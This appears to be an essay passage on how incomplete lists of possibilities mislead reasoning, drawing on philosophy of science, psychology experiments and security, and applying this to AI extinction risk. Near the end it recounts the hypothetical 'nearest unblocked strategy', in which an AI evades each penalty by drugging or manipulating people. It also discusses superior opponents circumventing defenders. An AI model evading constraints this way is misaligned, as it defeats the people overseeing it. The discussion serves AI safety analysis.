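Stanford extends this to the present. Today's theories are more successful than Darwin's, but today's theorists have much the same minds and still argue by elimination about things too small, too distant or too far in the past to observe directly. So they should also expect to be missing alternatives.

Novick and Scholl accept that inference to the best explanation is risky in the way Stanford describes, but deny that biologists relied on it. Most of Darwin's colleagues rejected pangenesis, including people who accepted evolution. The critic George Henry Lewes agreed that it explained the facts better than any earlier attempt, but complained that all its elements were inferences and that nobody had shown that gemmules existed. The Italian botanist Federico Delpino made nearly the same complaint. Both applied the old *vera causa* ("true cause") ideal, which requires evidence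 that a cause exists and can produce the effect, apart from the fact that it would explain the effect. Early geneticists followed this standard when they traced inherited differences to chromosomes, as did biochemists when they showed that nucleic acids carry those differences.

Other critics reply that modern science is better organized to find alternatives than Victorian science was. There are more scientists, and they compete to overturn one another's theories. This is a fair but limited reason to expect them to find a larger share of the alternatives, because scientists who share their training also share blind spots. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, defends Stanford's argument against the charge that it adds nothing to older doubts based on the failure of past theories.

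The *vera causa* standard is also a practical test for arguments outside biology. An explanation supported only by the failure of its rivals is in the same position as pangenesis. The explanation that someone forgot to lock the door has independent support, because we already know that people forget things.

### When finding no rival supports a theory

String theorists, who have few experiments to appeal to, sometimes argue that if scientists have looked hard for an alternative to a theory and found none, that is a reason to believe the theory. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) proved in *The No Alternatives Argument* that it can be, within limits.

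They ask whether a theory H is "empirically adequate", meaning consistent with all past and future observations. Failing to find a rival doesn't bear on this directly. It bears on how many rivals there are to find, and that number bears on H. If there are few, scientists who found a theory that fits the data had few chances to pick a wrong one. Dawid and colleagues need five conditions:

1. Once you know how many alternatives exist, learning that nobody has found one tells you nothing more about whether H is adequate.
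2. The difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of alternatives.
3. More alternatives never make it more likely that scientists will fail to find one, and a harder problem never makes it less likely.
4. More alternatives never make H more likely to be adequate.
5. You consider at least two different numbers of alternatives possible, and for some such pair the smaller number makes both the failed search and the adequacy of H strictly more likely.

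If these hold, the failed search raises the probability of H. This is true even if there may be infinitely many alternatives, as long as you aren't certain that there are. Herzberg (2014), in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, also proved a version that relaxes the second condition. The proof resembles Eva and Hartmann's result about failed searches for good arguments, which also relies on uncertainty about how many things there are to find.

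The increase can be small, because the search may have failed only because the problem is too hard for the people working on it. Suppose physicists think it equally likely that H has no alternatives and that it has many. H has an 80 percent chance of being adequate in the first case and 20 percent in the second, so its overall chance starts at 50 percent. They also think it equally likely that the problem is manageable and that it is too hard. If there are many alternatives, they have a 90 percent chance of finding one when the problem is manageable and no chance when it is too hard.

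They search and find nothing. This raises the probability that H is adequate from 50 to 59 percent, but the probability that the problem is too hard for them rises more, from 50 to 65 percent. If they had known from the start that the problem was manageable, finding nothing would have raised the probability that H is adequate to 75 percent.

The argument gives strong support only if scientists have independent grounds for thinking they would have found a rival explanation. Dawid and colleagues suggest looking at the research program's record. If similar theories in the same field have repeatedly made correct predictions, there were probably few alternatives to them, and perhaps there are few to the new one. Their example of a no alternatives argument is the Higgs mechanism, which explains how particles get mass. From the 1980s, physicists were confident that nothing else could account for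 the data, and they expected to find evidence of it at the Large Hadron Collider, as they did in 2012. But they made the argument for the general mechanism and placed no particular trust in any one detailed version of it, like the physicist who concludes only that light is some sort of wave.

van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] no alternatives argument*, objects that the proof begs the question, since it can persuade only people who already accept that theories can gain support without observations of what they describe. Tushar Menon argues that the support is significant only if people choose implausible starting probabilities for the number of alternatives. Dawid, in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replies that the required probabilities are plausible in a successful research field. His reply again depends on a record of success,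 which many fields lack.

### The sun at Fatima

Bostock's example of the sun miracle is a dispute over this kind of inference. In 1917 three Portuguese children said that the Virgin Mary would perform a great miracle on 13 October. *The Fatima Sun Miracle* (Alexander, 2025) describes what followed. About 70,000 people gathered at Fatima. The clouds parted, and witnesses reported a pale sun that didn't hurt their eyes, spun, flashed different colors and seemed to plunge toward the earth. About 150 accounts survive. Alexander traced sixty to their sources, and only two of the witnesses clearly said they had seen nothing unusual.

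Ethan Muse argues that no natural explanation fits. In a reply to Alexander, Muse, in *It Wasn't The Sun!*, rules out the main candidates in turn:

- **Clouds dimmed the sun.** Muse found fifteen accounts that clearly describe the clouds, and in all of them the cover was partial or intermittent. A lawyer named José Garrett wrote that nobody could have mistaken what he saw for the sun behind fog.
- **Staring at the sun caused an illusion.** Such effects need very bright light. If clouds made the sun comfortable to look at, Muse argues, they also made it too dim to cause the illusion. Some witnesses also reported colors on people's faces and clothes without looking at the sun.
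- **The crowd saw what it expected to see.** People miles away reported the same thing, and Muse cites reports from beaches 120 km to the south and 160 km to the north, where he thinks nobody was expecting a miracle.

Alexander's natural explanation combines an illusion with the effects of cloud and expectation. People on an internet forum about staring at the sun describe the sun swirling and turning purple. Pilgrims who stared at it in Medjugorje, in Bosnia, have reported similar sights, and a few injured their eyes. Alexander also doubts the distant witnesses. In the nearby village of Alburitel, people had blackened pieces of glass that morning to watch the sky, so they were expecting something. And if the event was visible for twenty miles, about 150,000 people outside Fatima could have seen it, yet Alexander found only four to six accounts from them.

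This leaves much unexplained. Some people stare at the sun daily for years without seeing anything odd, while nearly everyone at Fatima seems to have seen it at once. Alexander called the result at best a "very tenuous, skeletal draft" of an explanation. Bostock treated the question as resolved, but Rohin Shah quoted Alexander's verdict as a reason to find the example weak.

It bothered Alexander that nobody else seemed to have noticed an illusion like this, although people have always stared at the sun. In a follow-up, *Highlights From The Comments On Fatima*, he reports that two readers pointed him to fire kasina, a Buddhist practice of gazing at a flame. He had written 30,000 words on the subject without coming across it. The parallel shows that the list of natural possibilities was still growing after two determined people had worked through it, though it doesn't prove that the crowd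 saw an illusion.

A commenter on Bostock's post thought Muse's method was sound. Muse had examined the natural explanations he could think of until a miracle seemed more likely than any that remained. But the commenter thought Muse started with too high a probability for the supernatural, was more credulous in one direction than the other, and didn't allow for the fact that Fatima is famous because it is the hardest case to explain.

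The starting probability matters a lot. Suppose a search like Muse's would find a satisfactory natural explanation 99 percent of the time if there was one. Its failure then multiplies the odds of a miracle by 100. After the same failed search, someone who began at odds of 1 to 10 should end at 10 to 1, or 91 percent, while someone who began at 1 to a million should end at 1 to 10,000.

Selection weakens the evidence further. If the world contained 1,000 reported miracles, all with natural causes, the same search would fail on about ten of them, and people who wanted to argue for miracles would write about those ten. David Manheim, another commenter on the post, similarly said that believers were looking for events they couldn't explain, so they unsurprisingly found some. An unexplained case is strong evidence only if it is harder to explain than we would expect the hardest of a thousand natural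 cases to be. Muse would say that Fatima meets this standard because the children named the day in advance. But there have also been many prophecies, and people tend to forget the ones that failed.

On this view, Muse's inference fails mostly for reasons other than an incomplete list. But Bostock's diagnosis is not wrong, because the 99 percent detection rate is a claim about how complete the list is. If strange sights in the sky often have causes that nobody thinks of for a century, the detection rate is much lower, and a miracle is much less likely.

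### Comparing the feelings of animals

Rethink Priorities did not eliminate rival explanations in the ordinary sense when it estimated "welfare ranges", which compare how intense an animal's best and worst experiences can be with how intense a human's can be. Its researchers surveyed evidence for about ninety traits in eleven farmed species, including pigs, chickens, salmon, shrimp and bees. Some traits, such as play and anxiety-like behavior, are signs of feeling, and others, such as several kinds of learning, are signs of cognitive ability. The researchers then combined several models of how an animal's traits might relate to the intensity of its experience, one of which used the number of neurons.

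Bostock's complaint about free association applies to both the traits and the "theories of consciousness", which seems to be Bostock's term for these models. Bostock considers the resulting numbers nearly meaningless and thinks a reader would do better to look at the observations of each animal's behavior and trust their intuition. One commenter doubted that Bostock's account of what Rethink Priorities had done was plausible.

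Leaving a few traits off the list makes the estimate somewhat worse, whereas missing a single route to extinction can make a conclusion of "no risk" completely wrong. Suppose a simple model scores an animal by the share of relevant traits it has, and the animal has 30 of the 90 listed, or 33 percent. If the researchers overlooked another ten, the correct score is between 30 and 40 percent. The estimate is badly wrong only if the researchers missed many traits that differ systematically from the ones they listed, or if traits of this kind have little to do with how much an animal can feel.

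The models are more vulnerable, since an average of wrong models may not be close to the truth. Manheim defended Rethink Priorities. He thinks lists fail mainly in adversarial settings, where someone looks for the options that others have failed to block. Nobody is trying to keep the correct theory of consciousness off the list, so there is no prior reason to think most of the probability lies outside it. He added that we know our present theories are wrong, because nobody has yet explained consciousness, but that they seem likely to be at least near the right answer.

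When no opponent is hiding the truth, there is one less reason to expect it to be missing. Stanford's reason still applies, because Darwin missed the mechanism of heredity even though nobody was hiding it from him. Dawid and colleagues note that their argument is hard to apply to philosophical theories because those have no history of empirical tests, and the same is true of claims about how strongly a shrimp can feel. So neither Manheim nor Bostock can check Manheim's view that the current theories are near the truth.

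Manheim agreed that it is reasonable to rely on the behavioral observations when nobody has a correct theory. But a reader who does so still depends on which behaviors the researchers thought to look for, and combines the observations using a rule that nobody else can inspect.

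## How complete are the lists people make?

Bostock and Manheim disagree about how much is missing from a list that nobody can check. Psychologists have measured how much people leave out when the list can be checked, at least roughly, such as the reasons a car won't start. In these experiments, people usually left out a good deal and underestimated how much they had missed.

### The car that won't start

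Engineers use fault trees to work out how a complex system could fail. A fault tree is a diagram with the failure at the top and its possible causes branching out below. A tree for a salt mine that stores nuclear waste, for example, might include volcanic activity, accidental drilling and a meteorite strike. Somebody has to decide which branches to draw. In *Fault Trees* (1978), the psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice missing branches.

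The researchers showed college students a tree of the reasons a car might fail to start. One group saw the full tree, which had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with three of the named branches removed. The instructions warned everyone that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities". The students then estimated how many out of every 100 starting failures came from each category.

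In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) conclude from students' estimates of why cars fail that "what was out of sight was effectively out of mind". Students who saw a full tree of causes attributed 39 failures in 100 to the starting system, the ignition and mischief, and 7.8 to "all other problems". Other students saw a tree without those three branches. Leaving out the branches doesn't make those failures less common, so these students should have attributed 46.8 to "all other problems", but they attributed only 14.0. They gave most of the difference to the branches they could see, raising the battery's share, for instance, from 26.4 to 43.2.

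| Who saw the short tree | Branches removed | "All other" on the full tree | "All other" should have been | It was | Share of the missing causes that moved to "all other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8 | 46.8 | 14.0 | 16% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8 | 61.1 | 22.7 | 28% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0 | 44.1 | 21.5 | 41% |

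The mechanics in the last row were professionals who averaged about 15 years' experience. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved 41 percent of the missing causes to the right place, compared with 16 percent for the students who saw the same tree. But the mechanics still misplaced more than half, and the groups were too small for the exact figures to mean much.

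A second study found the same pattern, and people who saw a short tree also gave a lower overall probability that the car would fail to start. This is the result that matters most for arguments about extinction, because it suggests that leaving out routes can lower someone's estimate of the total risk as well as distort how they divide it up.

Neither study compared the answers with records of real breakdowns. The figure of 46.8 comes from other students, so the experiment shows that the groups' answers are inconsistent, but not which group was closer to the truth. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a cause seemed more important when they drew it as two branches instead of one, so adding branches can distort an estimate too.

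### Writing the list yourself

The students and mechanics judged a list that someone else had made. *Hypothesis Generation* (Gettys, Manning and colleagues, 1980) reports three years of experiments at the University of Oklahoma in which people mostly wrote their own lists.

In one task, researchers could measure how often people's lists included the right answer, which is rarely possible. Participants learned which courses a student had taken and were told to list the student's possible majors, ignoring any with less than a 2 percent chance. The researchers calculated how likely each major was from the university's 166,858 enrollment records. A perfect list under the 2 percent rule would have included the student's real major 88.9 percent of the time. Lists by third- and fourth-year students included it 47.7 percent of the time, and lists by professional curriculum advisers, whose job is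 to know which courses go with which majors, included it 50.6 percent of the time.

A computer then showed participants suggestions drawn from associations collected from many people. After they added some of these to their lists, the figures rose to 57.0 percent for the students and 60.3 percent for the advisers. So the lists had been incomplete partly because people failed to recall plausible majors that they could recognize when they saw them.

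Groups did better than individuals, but they still often missed the real major. In another version of the task, one person's list included it 33.5 percent of the time. The combined lists of four people who had worked alone included it 54.0 percent of the time. That figure would have been about 80 percent if their misses had been independent, so the four tended to miss the same majors. Four people who worked together listed the real major only 42.7 percent of the time, so talking to one another seems to have made them lose some ideas.

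Thomas Mehle returned to broken cars in another study from the same laboratory, *Hypothesis generation in an automobile malfunction inference task*. Mehle asked mechanics from the university's motor pool, and students who said they knew something about cars, to think aloud about what might be wrong with a car. The mechanics named an average of 3.36 possible causes per problem and the students 3.43. After Mehle discarded the illogical causes, the participants' combined lists contained an average of 17.8 per problem, so a typical person had thought of about 19 percent of them. A mathematical model gave a higher estimate of 21.5 possible causes, which would lower that share to 16 percent.

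The lists may have been better than these counts suggest because, in Bostock's terms, a list can omit most of the possibilities and still cover most of the probability. The three causes a mechanic names could easily be more likely than the other fourteen put together, and the researchers had no way to check. The majors task is better evidence because it measured probability directly, and the lists fell well short there too.

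People's confidence in their lists is harder to excuse. Suppose three people list entirely different causes for the same fault, and each is 80 percent sure that the true cause is on their own list. Their probabilities add up to 240 percent, so they can't all be right to be so confident. Mehle's participants gave estimates for their own lists, and the researchers calculated that if all those estimates were correct, the combined list's probability would have to be 504 percent.

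Other experiments asked people to compare a list with a catch-all of "all other hypotheses". Most people gave the list too much probability and the catch-all too little. The error was smaller if the researchers first asked them to think of things that belonged in the catch-all, or showed them some, and larger when the list was their own. Gettys and colleagues describe people who judged their own lists as "fat and happy" when they should be "thin and worried". They suggest that these people had already listed nearly everything they could think of, and so had little left to help them imagine what was missing. If so, the same failure of memory that makes a list short also keeps people from noticing that it is short, much as in Kahneman's "What you see is all there is".

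In another task, identifying an unknown area on a map, the average participant came up with about three good ideas per problem, out of at least 26. General intelligence and school achievement were only weakly related to how well people did, which fits Bostock's view that clever people are not especially protected from the mistake. A test asking for unusual uses of household objects, such as a coat hanger, was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.51.

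The first idea on a list also affects the rest. Participants in one experiment tried to identify a place where most people spend only a short time, which has unusual smells and which opens only during business hours. Those who heard the suggestion "bakery" were more likely to think of restaurants and flower shops, while those who heard "dump" were more likely to think of chemical plants and public restrooms. Both sets of answers fit the clues. Similarly, someone who begins a list of threats with a pandemic may think of other weapons and never consider unintended harms.

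People may also stop looking sooner than they should. In an early study by Gettys and a colleague, participants seemed to add a new hypothesis only if it could compete with their best existing ones. That is sensible for a mechanic looking for the one thing wrong with a car, but not for someone adding up a risk. Twenty mutually exclusive routes with a probability of 0.5 percent each add up to 10 percent, even though none of them looks like a leading contender.

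### Why naming a cause makes it seem likelier

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offer a general account of results like these. They propose that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description has some "support", written s, which is the strength of the evidence for it that comes to mind. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is then:

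s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

The theory assumes that a general description, such as "all other problems", has no more support than the combined support for its parts when they are named separately, and usually has less. Naming the parts reminds people of causes they had overlooked, or makes familiar ones more vivid.

Suppose the battery, fuel and engine branches of the car tree have a combined support of 8, and "all other problems" has a support of 2. A person will judge that other problems cause 2/10, or 20 percent, of failures. Now the researcher replaces "all other problems" with four lines: starting system (support 2), ignition (1.5), mischief (0.5) and anything else (1). If the support of the parts simply adds up, the total is 5, and the person now attributes 5/13, or 38 percent, of failures to the same problems, despite having learned nothing about how often cars break down. The share for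 the battery, fuel and engine branches falls from 80 percent to 62 percent.

The theory also predicts that people's probabilities will add up to 100 percent for two options but to more than 100 percent for several. Suppose exactly one of three explanations is true, and each has a support of 4. When someone judges the first, they lump the other two together as "something else", which has a support of 6 rather than 8. The first explanation gets 4/10, or 40 percent, and "something else" gets the remaining 60 percent. But each of the other two explanations also gets 40 percent when its turn comes, so the three add up to 120 percent.

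Tversky and Koehler's experiments confirmed the main predictions. The excess was smaller when people estimated how often something happens than when they gave a probability. The students in the car experiment estimated how many failures out of 100 had each cause, so the omissions had a large effect on their estimates even in the format that produces a smaller excess.

Random error could explain part of the excess even if memory plays no role. A person who believes something has a 1 percent chance can overstate it by ten points but understate it by only one. Errors therefore tend to raise estimates of very small probabilities, and the more small parts there are, the more the total grows.

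### Other readings of the car experiment

"All other problems" may have received so little weight for reasons other than forgetting. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tried to separate three explanations, which they call availability, ambiguity and credibility. The availability explanation is that the missing causes don't come to mind.

The second explanation is that people do think of the missing causes but are unsure where they belong. A student who sees no battery branch may reasonably count a flat battery as an ignition problem. There are some hints of this in the original figures. When the battery, fuel and engine branches were missing, ignition's share rose from 14.4 to 34.3, while mischief's rose only from 5.1 to 7.3, and few people would mistake a flat battery for mischief. But when the other three branches were missing, the remaining ones all grew by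 a similar factor, between 1.5 and 1.7, which looks more like students dividing the whole total among the causes they were shown.

The third explanation is that people trust whoever drew the tree. The instructions described the named branches as the "major" ones, so a student could sensibly infer from the misleading diagram that anything the researchers had left out was minor. Readers of an expert's list of AI risks may reason the same way, and they will be right if the expert chose the items well. But trust in someone else can't explain why the Oklahoma participants were more overconfident about their own lists than about lists the researchers gave them.

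The decision researchers Craig Fox and Robert Clemen have emphasized a different explanation, which they call partition dependence. People who are unsure how to divide a total tend to start by giving each listed category an equal share, and then don't adjust far enough. An equal share is about 14 percent with seven categories and 25 percent with four. This would explain why people give a cause more weight when it is split into two branches.

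A pull towards equal shares can't fully explain the results for the short trees, though. It could have lowered "all other problems" from 46.8 towards 25, but shouldn't have lowered it any further, and both groups of students and the mechanics gave that category less than 25. They seem to have treated the catch-all as less than a full category, as one would expect if they thought of few of its contents or assumed those contents were minor.

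### When a longer list misleads

The same experiments give reasons to distrust long lists. Suppose someone knows nothing about AI and gives every option an equal share. If the options are "AI causes human extinction" and "it doesn't", this person puts the chance of extinction at 50 percent. If the first option is split into an engineered pandemic, a nuclear war, a ruined climate and some other route, their estimate rises to 80 percent. Nobody is quite that naive, but a weaker tendency to do this would still raise the estimate each time someone added a route to the list.

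Reluctance to assign very small probabilities has a similar effect. If a forecaster gives every route at least a 1 percent chance and considers 100 independent routes, the implied chance that at least one happens is 63 percent or more, however far-fetched they are.

Detail can also make a single scenario more convincing than it should be. The chance that two things both happen can't be greater than the chance of either one. "The factory will lose its main customer and close next year" is therefore no more likely than "the factory will close next year", which covers closing for any reason. But the first version can seem more probable because it tells a story. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, suggest that the combination may better resemble what people expect to happen. Their paper covers political forecasting, and they found the error among experts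 as well as lay people.

Merely discussing an unlikely hazard can make it easier to imagine, and so make it seem more likely, whatever the evidence. Slovic and colleagues give the example of researchers working on recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms, who publicly raised the remote possibility that something dangerous might escape from a laboratory. People praised them at first. Then the debate became heated, the scariest scenarios got the most publicity, and many people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical.

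When someone's estimate rises as their list of possibilities grows, the rise alone doesn't show whether they are correcting an omission or inflating the total. Reminding a mechanic that ignition faults can stop a car corrects an omission, but splitting one fault into five can inflate the total without adding anything the mechanic had missed.

### Lists for something that has never happened

All these experiments scored people against a reference, such as a full tree, a university's records or a pool of other people's lists. There are no records of human extinction from AI, and a pool of lists is only a partial substitute. Pooling lists can reveal workable routes that one person missed, but it can't show that the pool is complete. Mehle could also throw out illogical causes fairly easily, whereas people who argue about AI often disagree about which routes would work.

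The laboratory percentages therefore don't carry over, but the direction of the error is more likely to. Gettys and colleagues found that people made incomplete lists in every experiment that measured performance, and overestimated how complete their lists were in every experiment that measured confidence. The topics were as different as college majors, animals and broken cars.

Lists of routes to extinction may be even less complete, because the participants in Oklahoma were searching their memories of universities and cars, and nobody has memories of an AI catastrophe. Slovic and colleagues quote Robert Kates, who studied people living on flood plains and noticed their "inability to conceptualize floods that have never occurred". People seemed to worry only about losses as large as those from recent floods, or smaller.

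There are also reasons to think such lists would be better. Someone who studies AI risk professionally can spend months on a list, read other people's and invite criticism, while most of the participants were students doing an exercise. But more time and expertise don't guarantee a complete list. The nuclear reactor at Browns Ferry in Alabama had five emergency cooling systems, but their control cables ran close together, and a single fire damaged all five. Slovic and colleagues list several such cases, which they chose because something had gone wrong, so the cases show that experts miss things but not how often.

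Gettys (1983) concludes in *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes* that a decision can be the best possible according to a person's model of a problem and still be bad, because the model left something out.

The students in the car experiment could think about 100 cars that wouldn't start and count how many had each fault. Extinction could happen only once, so forecasters usually have to give a single probability instead. Tversky and Koehler found that the wording of a list distorts judgment more when people give a single probability than when they count cases.

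## What changes when an opponent chooses the route?

In his comment on Bostock's post, David Manheim said that listing what could go wrong usually works, but that it stops working in adversarial settings, where someone is actively looking for whatever the list omits. Checking a car's battery doesn't change what is wrong with the car, but a burglar who finds the front door locked may try a window.

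Once a defender has blocked every route on the list, an opponent will probably use one that isn't on it. The opponents Manheim had in mind were people breaking into computers, an AI trying to kill people, and debaters choosing which arguments to present.

His account doesn't cover every failure. An opponent makes omissions more harmful, but people also leave out possibilities when they have no opponent. Nobody was hiding the right answer from the students and advisers in the Oklahoma experiments, yet the majors they listed covered only about half of the probability.

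### Ten routes, eight of them closed

Suppose there are ten routes to a disaster, each with an independent 50 percent chance of being workable, and the defenders close eight of them.

If an accident strikes one of the ten routes at random and causes the disaster when that route works, the chance of disaster starts at 50 percent. After the closures, the accident has to strike one of the two open routes and that route has to work, so the chance falls to 2/10 × 1/2, or 10 percent.

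An opponent who can find and use any working route fails only if no open route works. With all ten open, the chance of failure is 0.5^10, or about 0.1 percent, so the opponent succeeds about 99.9 percent of the time. With two open, the chance of failure is 0.5^2, or 25 percent, so the opponent still succeeds 75 percent of the time.

| Routes closed | Chance that the accident causes disaster | Chance that the opponent does |
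|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 25% | 96.9% |
| 8 | 10% | 75% |
| 9 | 5% | 50% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% |

Each closure lowers the risk from the accident by five percentage points. The first five closures together lower the risk from the opponent by only three points, and the last one lowers it by fifty. Someone who closes the only eight routes they can think of has removed four fifths of the risk from the accident and a quarter of the risk from the opponent.

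Few opponents can find every working route. An opponent who finds each working route only 20 percent of the time succeeds 65 percent of the time with ten routes open and 19 percent with two. If the opponent finds each only 2 percent of the time, the success rate falls from 9.6 percent to 2 percent, nearly the same proportional drop as for the accident. So a list helps a good deal against a clumsy opponent.

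The example also assumes that the routes are independent. If all ten require the opponent to get into the same building, and there is a 50 percent chance that this is possible, then either all ten work or none do. Closing eight of them leaves the opponent's chance at 50 percent. But a defender who noticed that every route depends on entering the building could secure it and close all ten, without knowing the details of each route.

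### Blocking attacks and removing assumptions

People who work in computer security train themselves to think like an opponent. Schneier (2008), in *The Security Mindset*, recalls opening a toy ant farm with a friend. Instead of ants, the box contained a card on which the buyer wrote the address where the company should mail them. The friend was surprised that ants could come by mail, but Schneier found it more interesting that the company would send a tube of live ants to anyone a customer named.

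Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks this kind of cleverness is the easier half of the skill. He explains why in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization he co-founded. "Ordinary paranoia" means imagining attacks and blocking each one. Someone with the full "security mindset" also looks for a reason no attack of a certain kind can work, so that the system's safety depends on fewer assumptions.

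Yudkowsky's example is a computer that has to check passwords. An ordinary paranoid worries that someone will read the password file, so they hide it in a protected part of the disk, then encrypt it and hide the key somewhere else. They could encrypt that key and hide a second one, and so on up to seven keys, but an attacker who has found a way to read the disk directly will probably get all seven. The two beacons on Flight 447 had the same problem, because one violent crash could break both.

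The better solution is for the computer to store a "one-way hash" of each password instead of the password itself. A hash is a scrambled version that is easy to compute from the password but practically impossible to reverse. When someone logs in, the computer hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash, so an attacker who reads the entire file of hashes still doesn't know what to type.

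A defender who hides the file has to claim that nobody can read it, and their only support for that claim is that they have blocked every method they could think of, which is exhaustive free association. A defender who uses a hash doesn't need to know how many ways there are to read a file. They only need to claim that nobody can reverse the hash, and specialists can study that claim and try to refute it.

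The hash doesn't protect someone whose password is "password", and an attacker might capture a password from the computer's memory before the computer scrambles it. Yudkowsky mentions both problems, and recommends protecting the file as well in case the hash has a secret weakness. Using a hash is an improvement because it blocks one whole kind of attack, but the defender may still be relying on a list of the other kinds.

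The same approach can protect people who aren't especially imaginative. Companies used to send automatic emails from made-up addresses at donotreply.com, assuming that replies went nowhere. Then somebody registered the domain and received the replies, some of which contained bank details and information about military bases in Iraq. A company could have avoided this by working out what people might send, or by using an address it controlled, which would have worked even if nobody there had thought of bank details.

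Some readers doubt that these are two separate ways of thinking rather than better and worse versions of one. One pointed out that the payments company PayPal succeeded largely by fighting fraud, although its founders hadn't expected fraud to be a problem. This is a fair objection to the idea that only people with a rare talent can protect a system. But PayPal could lose money to a new trick, learn from it and block it the following week. That approach works only if the defender can survive the attacks that succeed, so it can't be relied on to prevent extinction.

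### Why ability makes a list less complete

Yudkowsky often uses chess to explain what it is like to face a more capable opponent. In *Belief in Intelligence*, on the website Read the Sequences, he explains that when he calls Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, a better player than some ordinary grandmaster, he means that he expects Kasparov to win, even though he can't predict either player's moves. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport can be confident of arriving without knowing any of the turns in advance. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares updated the chess example for the website of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, using the chess program Stockfish 17. It is easy to predict that Stockfish will beat a human, even though predicting its moves would require playing as well as it does.

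A beginner playing Stockfish should expect to lose even if they have checked every way of losing they know, found no threat, and can't think of any other way to lose. Beginners who are about to lose often see no threat, so seeing none is hardly evidence of safety. In the formula for failed searches, the detection rate is close to zero. The beginner's confidence that Stockfish will win comes from its record against other players. There is no such record for AI systems trying to defeat humanity, and critics of the analogy complain that a claim about routes nobody can name is untestable.

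The detection rate falls because a more capable opponent has more routes to choose from, while the defender's list stays the same length. Suppose a defender can think of 20 routes and finds that none of them works. An opponent of similar ability has 25 routes available, and a far more capable one has 200. Suppose also that at most one route works, and that each available route is equally likely to be the one. The defender's search then has a detection rate of 80 percent against the first opponent and 10 percent against the second. If the probability that a working route exists started at 20 percent, the failed search lowers it to about 5 percent against the first opponent but only to 18 percent against the second. The starting probability should probably be higher for the second opponent.

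The routes people fail to list may also be close to the ones they have blocked. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky and others explained ideas about AI, describes programmers who give an AI the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps with the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it finds that giving people heroin would score higher, so the programmers add a penalty for that. The best remaining plan is to give people cocaine. If the programmers penalize every known drug, the best remaining plan is to give people a new one. If they forbid the AI to administer any drug, the best plan is to pay humans to do it, and later to run advertisements that persuade people to take heroin voluntarily.

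Each penalty rules out one plan but leaves in place whatever made that plan score well, so similar plans still score well. Arbital compares this to people who obey the letter of a new law while still doing nearly what it was meant to stop. The problem arises only if the AI searches for whatever best achieves its goal and there are too many similar options for anyone to list. It doesn't arise in tic-tac-toe, because a programmer who forbids the center square can check the other eight and see that none is equivalent to it.

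Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that sensible developers would never build a system that maximizes a simple goal subject to a list of exceptions, because that design so obviously fails. He read the example as an argument against the design rather than as a prediction about AI in general. Yudkowsky suspected that other designs would involve a similar search once someone worked out the details.

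A defender may even fail to recognize a working route when someone points it out. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, gives the example of someone in the 11th century who wants to cool a house. They could understand a plan to bring in cold water from the river, but they wouldn't recognize a drawing of an air conditioner as a way to cool the house, because they don't know the physical facts that make it work. This is worse than the problem in the Oklahoma experiments, where people improved their lists when a computer showed them majors they had forgotten, because someone who is shown the air conditioner may still reject it as impossible.

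### What an opponent cannot do

Intelligence doesn't allow anyone to break the laws of physics. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson discuss chaotic systems, such as the weather, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. Weather forecasts become useless after about ten days. If the uncertainty doubles every day, measuring today's weather a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about ten days, and measuring it a million times more accurately extends it by only about twenty. No amount of intelligence removes the limit, because no measurement is perfectly precise. If human behavior is partly chaotic, as Heninger and Johnson think is likely, even a vastly superior mind would find it harder to manipulate people precisely over long periods.

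A limit of this kind rules out every plan that requires a detailed forecast of next year's weather, including plans nobody has thought of, but it leaves all other plans open. Critics replied that people cope with weather mostly by building things that work in any weather, and that a good pinball player keeps the ball away from the parts of the table where its path is hardest to predict. A capable opponent would likewise choose plans that don't depend on unpredictable things.

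Resources are another limit. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared humanity fighting a superior AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and argued that the details don't matter because the amateur will lose. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal tested how much of an advantage an amateur would need. The blogger estimated their own rating at about 1100 on the international scale, compared with about 3549 for the chess engine Stockfish 14, which would give them roughly one chance in 1.3 million of winning an even game. They won nine games out of ten when Stockfish played without its queen and about half when it played without its two bishops, but needed around fifty games to win one when it was missing a rook.

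Newer chess programs are better at winning with a piece missing. *Search-contempt* (2025) reports that before 2023 even the best programs could not consistently beat strong players at these handicaps. Since then, developers have trained versions of a program called Leela for such games. Against humans, Leela plays worse at queen odds if it looks too far ahead, because it starts to play like an ordinary program, which is weaker with a piece missing. Gillen (2025), in *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, writes that Leela overcomes its handicap "more often than not". One player reported that the version without a queen reaches ratings of 2,000 to 2,900 on the chess site Lichess, depending on the time allowed. Titotal's rating there was 1,600 at most, so they would now probably lose most games against it.

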